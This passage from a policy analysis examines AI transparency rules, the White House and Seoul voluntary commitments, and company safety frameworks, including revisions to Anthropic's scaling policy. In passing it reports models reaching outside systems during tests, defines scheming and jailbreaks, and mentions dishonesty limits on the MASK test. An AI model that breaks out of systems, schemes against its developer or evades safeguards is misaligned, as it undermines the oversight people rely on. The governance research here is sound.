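- intended and prohibited uses, and what a company needs to integrate the model
- the training process, including the reasons for key design choices
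- the data used for training, testing and validation
- the computing power used in training
- energy consumption

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. Developers should give downstream providers the items marked for them without waiting for a request. Authorities receive theirs only after the AI Office makes a request stating its legal basis and purpose.

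The parts on use have the clearest connection to safety. A company building a medical chatbot, for instance, can check which uses of the model the developer prohibits before it gives patients access to it. The company also has a commercial reason to read the document, while the public usually has none.

Because developers do not have to publish the form, outsiders cannot count how many have completed it or judge the answers. But on 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. Developers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most advanced models, had to answer extra questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs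 d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The requests are evidence against the claim that governments settle for documents they can check with a web link, since the law that produced the public summary also lets officials demand information from inside the company.

### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 became law in 2024 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites. The summary has twelve items:

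- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose
- the number of data points, which may be a range
- the types of data points
- whether the data includes copyrighted, trademarked or patented material
- whether the developer bought or licensed it
- whether it includes personal information
- whether it includes aggregate information about consumers
- how the developer cleaned or modified it, and why
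- when the collection took place
- when the developer first used the data
- whether the developer used synthetic data

A developer can answer some of these questions truthfully while revealing little. If it trained a model on a large part of the web, it can say that the data includes copyrighted material and personal information, but most readers would have assumed so. Individual authors still don't know whether the developer used their books. The law also sets no penalty of its own and assigns no agency to check the summaries.

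PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's first training data summaries closely followed the statute's wording, "high-level summary", and stopped well short of details about particular datasets. This may well be lawful. If so, the weakness lies in the statute as much as in the companies' answers.

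*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) makes a more general objection to both the Californian law and the EU summary. It argues that disclosing a dataset's contents will not bring accountability while the practices, standards and rationales behind AI systems stay hidden. The training section of the Model Documentation Form does require some of those rationales, but developers do not have to make them public.

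### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies' disclosure out of 100. Its researchers set 100 indicators, gather information about each company's main model, and give a point for each indicator on which the company has disclosed enough. Companies can then respond and add information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition, in which 34 indicators cover the resources that went into the model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects.

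| Edition | Average score | Companies | Indicators | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | 10 | Original 100 | Researchers' search of public material |
| 2024 | 58 | 14 | Original 100 | Reports from the companies |
| 2025 | 40.69 | 13 | Revised 100 | Reports from seven companies, researchers' search for six |

The method changed each time, so these averages can't simply be read as a rise followed by a collapse. In 2024 the questions stayed the same, but companies could score points by including previously unpublished information in their reports, which they did on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The index therefore led to a real gain in transparency.

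The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers changed the indicators substantially and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. Harder questions or newcomers that disclose little could each lower the average. Wan and colleagues also report that scores fell at companies they had assessed before, including by 29 points at Meta and 37 at Mistral, but the new indicators affect those figures too. The clearest sign of a decline is that some companies stopped disclosing particular facts, such as AI21 Labs, which published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The evidence therefore supports the claim that some companies became more secretive, but doesn't show that transparency fell by 17 points.

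Wan and colleagues also found that scores depend considerably on effort. Companies that prepared their own reports and worked with the researchers to update them scored much higher. IBM scored highest, with 95. Anthropic, whose information the researchers had to collect themselves, finished in the middle group, which averaged 36. Part of the difference between two companies' scores may therefore come from how much time their staff spent on the index.

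A transparency score is a poor guide to safety because its indicators measure disclosure. A company gets a point for disclosing its risk thresholds, whether they are strict or lax, and another for disclosing how much water it used in training. It can earn as much credit for publishing a test that shows its safeguards work badly as for one that shows they work well. This is sensible in an index of transparency, but it means the highest-scoring model may not be the safest.

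A high score on the index does not guarantee good disclosure elsewhere. A year after IBM's record score, the AI Accountability Lab listed four of IBM's Granite models as missing their EU training summaries. The index and the lab's list cover different models, and the list is preliminary. But at the least, IBM's legally required documents were not easy to find, even though the company had been willing to answer the index's questions.

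### What one development team thought of its duties

None of this shows whether paperwork takes effort away from controlling hazards. The most direct evidence on that question in AI work comes from a 90-minute workshop in November 2025 at a startup whose software helps industrial workers with training and tasks. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes how three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner considered 14 requirements drawn from the EU AI Act. In small groups, they described what they already did and suggested ways to meet each requirement. They then agreed as a group on the impact and effort of the suggestions.

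| Requirements | Impact | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users they are dealing with AI, human oversight, instructions for use | High | Low |
| Logging, performance testing, robustness, cybersecurity | High | High |
| Technical documentation, data governance, risk management | Low | High |

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos conclude that the staff valued duties that helped users or developers, and gave low ratings to those that mainly served auditors and regulators. Logging is the best example of a useful duty. The team already wanted better records of what its AI did, because customers' descriptions of errors were often incomplete. After installing a logging tool, an engineer said, "Now we can trace exactly what happened." In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, keeping the record reduced the effort needed for control.

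The staff, however, called the value of technical documentation beyond compliance "negligible". They already looked for risks while debugging and reviewing code, and thought a formal, auditable process would add little. After the workshop, seven of the eight agreed that governance requirements competed with product quality for time and resources. Their answers are consistent with governance work diverting effort from reducing risk, but the researchers did not measure hours or hazards, and product quality is only partly a matter of safety.

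The staff could also be wrong about impact. Engineers who look for risks informally may miss some that a formal process would make them consider, without knowing it. Some low ratings had more to do with unclear law. The team did not train its own models, so it struggled to tell what the data governance duties required of it, and the EU had not yet published the simplified documentation template it had promised small companies.

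The sample is one company, and the ratings are a single group consensus rather than eight separate judgements. Jarvers was the company's AI governance officer, so staff discussed governance in front of the colleague responsible for it, although an outside researcher helped run the session. The company's products fell outside the Act's high-risk category, so it was preparing voluntarily for duties that did not yet apply to it. A frontier developer with a compliance department might divide the work very differently.

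## The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, two years before the EU's training-data summaries became compulsory, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, describe two later rounds of signing. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. Each company promised to:

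1. red-team its models (attack them to find weaknesses), using its own staff and outside experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons, hacking, self-replication and bias
2. share information with other companies and governments about dangerous abilities and attempts to get round safeguards
3. protect the weights of its unreleased models, which are the numbers that make up a trained model
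4. reward outsiders who report weaknesses
5. mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them
6. publish reports on its models' abilities, limits, and suitable and unsuitable uses
7. do research on risks to society and give its trust and safety teams real power
8. support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and help students, workers and citizens with AI

Several of the commitments act directly on the steps that lead to harm. Red-teaming can reveal a dangerous ability before release. Guarding the weights matters because a thief with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Teaching students about AI is worthwhile but does not act on any of those steps.

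The commitments did not cover models already on the market. The July text applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" and named GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models a new one had to surpass, so a company could release something slightly weaker than GPT-4 without the commitments applying to it. In September the White House changed the comparison to the signing company's own most advanced model. This extended the commitments to companies far behind the leaders, but still left out any new model less powerful than the company's best. The companies said they would keep to the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The White House set no penalties and assigned nobody to check compliance.

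### Thirty yes-or-no questions

Wang and colleagues took phrases word for word from the commitments and turned them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, a method they modelled on the Foundation Model Transparency Index. For example, they split the commitment on societal risks into four questions about whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy, and protects children. To get the mark for empowering its teams, a company had to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act.

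The researchers counted only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks, news reports and outside analysis. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole group discussed the cases where the two differed. The scorers agreed 75.6% of the time, which is not especially high for yes-or-no questions, since two people tossing coins would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

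OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was about 53% based on the paper's table of individual scores, but Wang and colleagues give 52% in the published abstract. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places. Membership itself earned a company two of the 30 marks, which accounts for about 7 of the roughly 35 percentage points by which members led the other companies.

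The table below uses the individual scores. The counts are out of 16 companies.

| Commitment | Average score | Indicator met by most companies | Indicator met by fewest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% | Marking images (15) | Marking sound (14) |
| Public reporting | 64% | Reporting abilities (16) | Reporting safety evaluations (5) |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Advancing AI safety research (12) | Empowering trust and safety teams (2) |
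| Information sharing | 53% | Joining a forum (16) | Sharing with government (2) |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Using outside experts (8) | Covering all the named risks (2) |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | Supporting research (9) | Helping citizens understand AI (0) |
| Rewarding outside reports | 34% | Including AI in an existing bounty programme (7) | Setting up new bounties or prizes (4) |
| Protecting model weights | 23% | Secure storage (5) | Detecting insider threats (2) |

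The top score is partly due to the scoring method. Nine companies had no model that produced sound or images, so Wang and colleagues automatically gave them the marks for labelling such content. The other seven still averaged 84%, and labelling is among the easiest commitments to check, because anyone can inspect an image for its label.

The scores within each commitment are a better test of whether companies did what was easiest to display. All 16 companies got the mark for joining a forum, because all had joined a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the mark for sharing non-public information with the government, having signed agreements that let the institute test their models. Every company described what its model could do, but only five reported safety evaluations that met the researchers' standard. Both can go in the same document,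 so difficulty of publishing can't explain the difference. Describing a model's abilities helps to sell it, and a safety evaluation has to be done before it can be reported. Microsoft and Nvidia published some safety results but did not get the mark, because the results included nothing on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

Bounties for outside reports don't fit the pattern. A company can display a bounty programme with a single web page and has good reason to, yet half the companies scored zero. Ease of display explains some of the high scores, but cost and commercial interest probably explain as much.

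### What a zero can show

People are most likely to quote the result on model weights. According to the abstract, companies averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero, which Wang and colleagues call "systemically poor performance". But a company that guards its weights well and says nothing about it also scores zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything and that security is a legitimate reason for silence.

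How much a zero reveals depends on how likely a company would be to publish proof if it had any. Suppose that half of all companies follow some practice, that each of these publishes proof with probability $p$, and that the others never get the mark. Then the chance that a company with a zero follows the practice anyway is

$$P(\text{follows the practice}\mid\text{zero})=\frac{1-p}{2-p}$$

A bounty programme is useless if outsiders don't know about it, so $p$ might be 0.95. A zero then lowers the chance that the company has a programme from 50% to about 5%. For weight protection, $p$ might be only 0.3, and a zero lowers the chance from 50% to 41%. These values of $p$ are invented, but with any plausible values, the 34% on outside reports would be better evidence of neglect than the 17% on weights.

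The reasons given for individual zeros support this reading. Nvidia got no mark for detecting insider threats because it did not clearly say that it used such detection itself, although it provides related services to clients. Amazon also got no mark for this because the researchers found nothing specific to its Nova models. Meta and Nvidia had released the weights of their leading models for anyone to download, so those weights could be protected only before release. Some other signatories mostly do not develop models.

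The 17% average also depends on how one company, Palantir, is scored. The paper's introduction lists Palantir among the 11 companies with zero, but the table of individual scores gives it all three marks. Using the table's score leaves ten zeros and raises the average to 23%.

The figure shows that the companies published little evidence of protecting their weights, but it doesn't establish that the weights were poorly protected. Wang and colleagues have a good argument that companies could disclose more, since for every indicator but one, at least one company had published enough to get the mark. To find out whether the weights are safe, someone would have to examine company records or test the defences, and the study did neither.

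Published evidence can also make a company look better than it should. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming based on its system card for a model called o1. Yet Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first companies signed, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of another model, GPT-4o, into one week. A whistleblower told the Post that the company planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. Under the study's rules, news reports could not lower a score.

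Even the public evidence is open to dispute. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work, told Transformer that OpenAI's bounty programme excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had expanded the programme to include such problems, and gave it both marks for outside reports. They cite an OpenAI page from 2023, so a later change of policy doesn't obviously explain the disagreement. Stein-Perlman thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, which were worded so loosely that even a programme excluding many problems with models "arguably complies". The programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta, for instance, left out jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

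A larger gap in the evidence is that it doesn't show what the companies would have done without signing. The July 2023 signatories scored an average of 69% and the September group 42.5%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the first group's business better. If so, the scores may mostly reflect practices that the companies would have had anyway.

### The recommendations and the case for promises

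Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for future commitments:

- Commitments should be precise. Each should state a goal and say what evidence would show that a company has reached it.
- Commitments should be targeted. Governments should fit them to particular companies, or to a particular role such as developing models.
- Commitments should allow public verification. Companies could, for example, publish a report after six months listing what they did about each one.

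They give examples of better practice. In the separate 2024 White House commitments on sexual images made or shared without consent, Meta and Microsoft have different duties because they run different platforms. Anthropic keeps a web page that matches each of its commitments to the steps it has taken.

The recommendation on precision carries the risk that Wijen described in sustainability standards, where companies can follow concrete rules without achieving the goal. If a commitment specified 500 hours of red-teaming, a company could spend all 500 on easy attacks. Public verification suits some commitments better than others. A public report could show whether a bounty programme covers jailbreaks, but a report detailed enough to prove that model weights are secure might help someone steal them, so a confidential inspection would be more useful for weights.

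The main argument for voluntary commitments is speed. The first seven companies signed the White House commitments three years before the European Commission could enforce its rules for general-purpose models. Voluntary commitments are also flexible, since companies can try different ways of meeting them and use one approach in countries with different laws, without designing everything to reduce their legal risk.

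Several people told Transformer that commitments also let policymakers see prototypes of possible policies in action. Some later events are consistent with this. Companies signed further commitments in Seoul in 2024, and California law now requires a kind of public report that the signatories had promised voluntarily. The larger developers already knew how to write such a report by the time the law arrived, though this doesn't prove that the earlier promises made the law possible. Chris Painter of METR, the evaluation nonprofit, told Transformer that voluntary testing could not be relied on indefinitely and that external assessments "with teeth" would eventually be necessary.

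### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six companies signed a new set of voluntary commitments with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists them as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence", is two pages long, including a page of signatures. It says companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

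1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these and ensures that the company fixes the problems

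On paper, the new controls cover more of the chain than the 2023 commitments did, because they also apply during training, whereas the red-teaming promised in 2023 centred on major public releases. The wording on hacking followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached outside systems during tests. A proper audit would also require company records and access to staff, which makes the third layer hard to administer.

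Outsiders can check much less. The auditors report to the board committee, so the public may never learn what they find. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the commitments "morally binding". According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), he was also considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but did not say who might sit on it.

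The accord is also vague, like the 2023 commitments. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, quotes Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, as saying afterwards that the companies would "have to make (the commitments) more specific". That leaves the companies to decide what counts as an adequate control or an independent auditor. They also helped shape the original text. Duball cites a report by the news site Semafor that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta circulated a preliminary version before the White House meeting.

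It is hard to tell whether the administration chose this approach because it was easy to administer. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, which suggests a general dislike of regulation, including rules that would be easy to enforce. But Trump also gave a practical reason for self-policing, telling reporters that the models are very complex and very hard for an outsider to examine. The accord he had just signed nevertheless relies on an independent auditor to assess the companies' controls.

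## Company safety frameworks after the Seoul summit

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were stronger than the first White House commitments of ten months earlier. Each company agreed to name a level of risk it would not accept, to stop if it could not stay below that level, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, along with Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates.

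The forum post *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* reproduces the full text. Each company promised to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and explain how it chose them
- say how it will keep risks below those thresholds, and what it will do if a model reaches one
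- keep improving its methods, and give the work enough staff and money
- report publicly on all this, except where that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit
- explain what part outsiders play in checking its work

In the extreme case, a company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Keeping this promise would break the causal chain early, because it covers development as well as release. But the company itself sets the thresholds, judges whether a model has reached one and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. A footnote says outsiders or insiders should be able to tell when a model has breached a threshold, but it doesn't specify which of them will check. Companies may also change their approach, provided they publish their reasons.

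The forum post called the commitments about the best one could hope for, short of every company adopting a specific policy. It noted that they leave open where the thresholds lie and whether the safeguards are sufficient, which matter most and are hardest to evaluate. It also called it unfortunate that the text did not mention internal use or scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer. Three companies already had frameworks, and the post complained that people discussed which companies had one but paid almost no attention to what the documents said.

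### Who published a framework

In December 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by the evaluation nonprofit METR, listed 12 companies with frameworks. Ten were among the original 16 signatories, and the others were Nvidia and the startup Magic. Six signatories had published nothing: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu from the original group, and 01.AI and Minimax, which signed later. IBM had only summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how these documents change, still counted 12 in September 2026.

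The deadline seems to have had some effect. According to Zhu's dates, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Cohere all published frameworks between 3 and 11 February 2025, around the time of the French summit, though xAI's was a draft. Anyone could check online which companies had published a framework, but the commitments set no penalty for failing to do so.

### How an if-then rule works

A framework is largely a set of rules saying that if a model can do something dangerous, then the company will take certain precautions. METR's *Common Elements* (2025) finds that frameworks typically contain capability thresholds, protection for model weights, limits on how people can use the model, and conditions for halting its release. Anthropic's rule on known types of chemical and biological weapon shows how these fit together:

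1. The threshold is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.
2. If a model reaches it, Anthropic runs classifiers that block dangerous requests, exempts only trusted users, pays outsiders to find ways round the classifiers, and guards the weights against theft.
3. If the security measures were not ready, the version of the policy from May 2025 required a pause. Anthropic would stop training any model at least as capable as one that needed them until they were in place.

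The rule affects detection, the means to act and safeguards, which is more of the chain than a model card or disclosure form reaches. It also depends entirely on knowing whether a model has reached the threshold, which proved much less clear-cut than expected when the framework was written. Anthropic switched on these protections in May 2025. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of the policy's next major version, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

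### What the twelve documents commit companies to

The assessment that Zhu considers the most thorough scored all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The assessors scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, and gave less credit for "may consider" than for "will". Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the 12 for every criterion would score 54%.

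| Part of risk management | Median score | Score for copying every peer's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Identifying unknown risks was among the companies' weakest areas. Nine of the twelve scored zero on committing to look for kinds of danger they had not already listed, and the other three scored no more than 10%. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had set up a workstream to look for such dangers.

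Every company also scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is willing to accept. OpenAI, for example, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. But it does not say how likely such harm would have to be before it stopped, so the definition is consistent with both a one-in-ten chance and a one-in-a-million chance. This is a serious omission because the Seoul commitments asked above all for thresholds of intolerable risk.

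The median score for measures against loss of control, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, was 6%. Companies mostly described ongoing research or goals. These descriptions may be honest, because nobody yet has a proven method, but they don't let readers judge how prepared a company is for what some researchers consider the worst risk.

The last column of the table is some evidence against the claim that companies supply whatever is easy to check. Governance has the largest gap between what is typical and what at least one company already does, even though a risk committee or an executive risk officer is easy to set up and verify, and banks have had them for decades. Only G42, an Emirati company, had a dedicated risk committee of managers. If companies were simply adopting measures that are easy and visible, more of them would have one. Even the best practice in analysing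 risks scores low, but that is easier to excuse because good methods may not exist.

These scores are based only on the frameworks' text, so like the White House scores they can miss good private practice and reward promises that a company ignores. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. Like the transparency index, the scoring also gives credit for a threshold whether it is strict or lax. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five leading developers. Those companies may have good ideas, or they may find ambitious promises easy to make because their models are unlikely to trigger them. The assessors' own organisation had helped to write G42's framework, which came third.

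Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the leading companies. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. But it said the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numeric thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

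### What happens when companies revise them

A framework is useful as a promise only if it still holds when a company develops a dangerous model, so European and Californian rules cover revisions. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months and to send the AI Office each update within five business days, with a changelog of how and why the framework changed. California requires large developers that materially change their frameworks to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu argues that both rules leave the same gap, because a company can comply by describing its changes in general terms, without listing the commitments it altered.

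To find out how much such descriptions leave out, Zhu compared 12 pairs of successive versions from seven companies. The study traced 710 commitments and classed each as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved to another document, or new. A change counted as material if it altered any of these:

- what the commitment covers
- what triggers it
- who acts
- how firmly the company binds itself
- what it discloses
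- what follows from a test result

Replacing "will" with "may" is material, for instance, and renumbering a section is not.

Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments, and 230 of them (75%) weakened, removed or relocated one. The share stayed between 67% and 78% whichever company Zhu left out, so no single developer accounts for the result. Zhu classes a change that both strengthens and weakens a commitment as a weakening, and without these mixed cases the share is 70%. The 75% also excludes 173 commitments that companies added. If every addition counted as a strengthening, the share would fall to 48%. That is probably too generous, since a new commitment can be trivial, although removing an old one may also matter little if it was obsolete. These percentages count every change equally, regardless of how important the commitment is.

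Some individual changes are easier to judge:

- Google DeepMind had a threshold for models that speed up AI research, which it defined as progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The new version refers only to "historical rates", with no number. DeepMind's announcement said it had "sharpened" its definitions.
- OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version made outside evaluation discretionary, and none of the 12 items in its changelog mentioned this.
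- Meta had said it would not release a model that reached its "high" risk level. It now says it may deploy one if its safeguards reduce the risk enough, and its changelog states the change plainly.
- Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises this at least every 12. Its changelog says it adjusted the timing "to align with regulatory obligations".

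The Microsoft case is small, but it suggests how regulation could weaken a voluntary promise. The EU's code sets an interval of twelve months, which gave Microsoft a respectable reason to scale back its stricter commitment.

DeepMind's replacement of a number with the word "substantially" fits the claim that commitments have weakened, but not a simple story of drift towards the measurable. An outsider could have tried to check whether research had doubled in speed, but has much less to work with in judging whether it has sped up "substantially". xAI likewise replaced a numeric limit on how often its model could be dishonest in a test called MASK with general criteria for acceptable risk. The old limit was a poor safeguard, since a model could be dishonest nearly half the time and still pass. Even so, both changes made the commitments harder to check, while the frameworks remained as easy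 to find as before.

### What the changelogs leave out

Zhu then asked whether a reader of the company's own account of a revision would learn about each change. xAI published no account of any of its revisions, which leaves 392 material changes in eight pairs, including additions. The company's account did not mention 118 of them at all. For another 134, it named the general kind of commitment that had changed without giving the substance or direction. This gives two rates:

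$$\text{strict}=\frac{118+134}{392}\approx 64\%\qquad\text{lenient}=\frac{118}{392}\approx 30\%$$

A vague mention counts as a failure to identify the change under the strict rate but not under the lenient rate. The table shows both rates by direction.

| Type of change | Number | Unidentified, strict | Unidentified, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or relocated | 187 | 70% | 33% |
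| Strengthened | 54 | 52% | 30% |
| Added | 151 | 62% | 27% |

On the strict reading, companies failed to identify weakenings more often than strengthenings, a gap that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.022). On the lenient reading, the gap almost disappears. So companies usually hint that a commitment has changed, but are less likely to make the change clear when it is a weakening. Zhu sees this as a sign of decoupling, since an organisation with a formal structure to display would be expected to say more about what it adds than about what it loosens. Zhu does not infer intent, and changelog writers may simply be proud of the new parts.

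Zhu alone designed the study's categories and settled the disputed cases, and also held the hypothesis being tested. No other human coded the documents independently. Language models from Anthropic, one of the companies under study, helped with the first pass and did the reliability checks. Two of the models agreed well with Zhu on which commitments had weakened. They agreed less well on whether a company had announced a change, and that score fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of those disagreements were over whether a mention was clear or vague. The lenient rate is also sensitive to the coding, and was 53% before Zhu re-examined the disputed cases. The finding that most changes to existing commitments weaken them is therefore more reliable than any exact rate of disclosure.

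A marked-up copy showing every edit solves much of the problem. Anthropic publishes one for most of its revisions. In one example Zhu checked, the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while the company's written summaries did not fully identify two of them. Anthropic did not publish a marked-up copy for its largest revision, version 3.0. Its explanation of that revision ran to more than 14,000 words but left 58 of 86 material changes unidentified on the strict reading.

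### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, is the best test of what these revisions mean, because the company gave its reasons at length and critics examined them. The main changes were:

| | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause, unless a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards | Delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or all its closest rivals have strong safeguards |
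| Security against theft by states | A requirement for Anthropic at higher levels of capability | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Trigger for a full assessment | A fourfold increase in effective computing power, or six months of improvements | A report on overall risk every three to six months |
| Plans for improvement | Broad standards for future safeguards, mostly undefined | A public roadmap of specific, non-binding goals |

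One reading is that Anthropic's commitments became weaker. By Zhu's count, 56 of the 60 material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. The other reading is that Anthropic replaced bright lines that did not work with a fuller judgement of the risks. Zhu also counted 26 additions, many of them related to the new reports and roadmap.

Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its official reason is a collective action problem. Under this reasoning, the danger to the world depends on every developer, so if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development. Anthropic admits that this had not yet happened.

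Karnofsky sees both failures and successes in Anthropic's old policy. He believes it made the company's models harder to jailbreak on weapons-related requests. Blocking such requests reliably takes work from many teams with other priorities, and a public commitment gave them a common goal. This is direct but partisan testimony that a public commitment changed how a company controlled a hazard.

Karnofsky also thinks the policy distorted the company's security work. To meet its own standard, Anthropic worked hard to protect model weights, especially by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. He worries that it neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have helped against a wider range of threats. According to Anthropic's changelog for an earlier version of the policy, a rule requiring tests every three months had a similar effect. It had led teams to test often at the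 expense of thoroughness, so the company extended the interval to six months. Both cases resemble Holmstrom and Milgrom's teachers, who neglect what the exam leaves out. But the neglected work in each case was other safety work, so these cases are only partial evidence that effort shifts from controlling hazards to documenting them.

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to find its models dangerous. If a model crossed the next thresholds, Anthropic would have had to protect it against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing, possibly for years, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. On this argument, a strict rule about what a company must do once a model crosses a threshold biases its judgement of whether the model has crossed it, because the company has a strong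 incentive to conclude that the model falls just short.

Williams and Freund accept much of this in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. They agree that the collective action problem is real, and they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. The old policy had an escape clause, which Anthropic widened in 2024, so a pause was never as certain as many people believed. They note that the company did not lower any existing safeguard. They first reacted negatively but came to see the new policy more favourably, preferring an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep.

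They still think dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps government action. A report in which the company admits high risk and justifies going ahead will not provoke the same response. They also fear that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will copy the retreat without adopting the new reports, and they argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it. The Future of Life Institute was less forgiving and recommended that the company reverse course on version 3.0.

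Karnofsky replies to those who wanted the old promise kept that it should be hard to change a good policy for bad reasons, but not to change policies in general. He does not think stricter commitments are always better, because people who find a rule unreasonable will follow its letter and ignore its purpose. This is a fair point about the rules on security and testing, but a weaker defence of removing the pause commitment, which was meant to bind the company when it would have strong commercial reasons to continue.

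The text of version 3.0 supports both readings, because it improves the detection of risk but weakens the response to a bad result. The new reports must assess overall risk, explain why Anthropic went ahead, and cover internal models that pose significant risks beyond those of its public ones. Williams and Freund know of no other frontier developer that does this in a structured way. The chief executive and a senior safety officer decide whether the risk is acceptable. If their case depends heavily on the risks that rivals already pose, the board and a separate trust must also approve the report. Nobody outside the company has a veto in either case.

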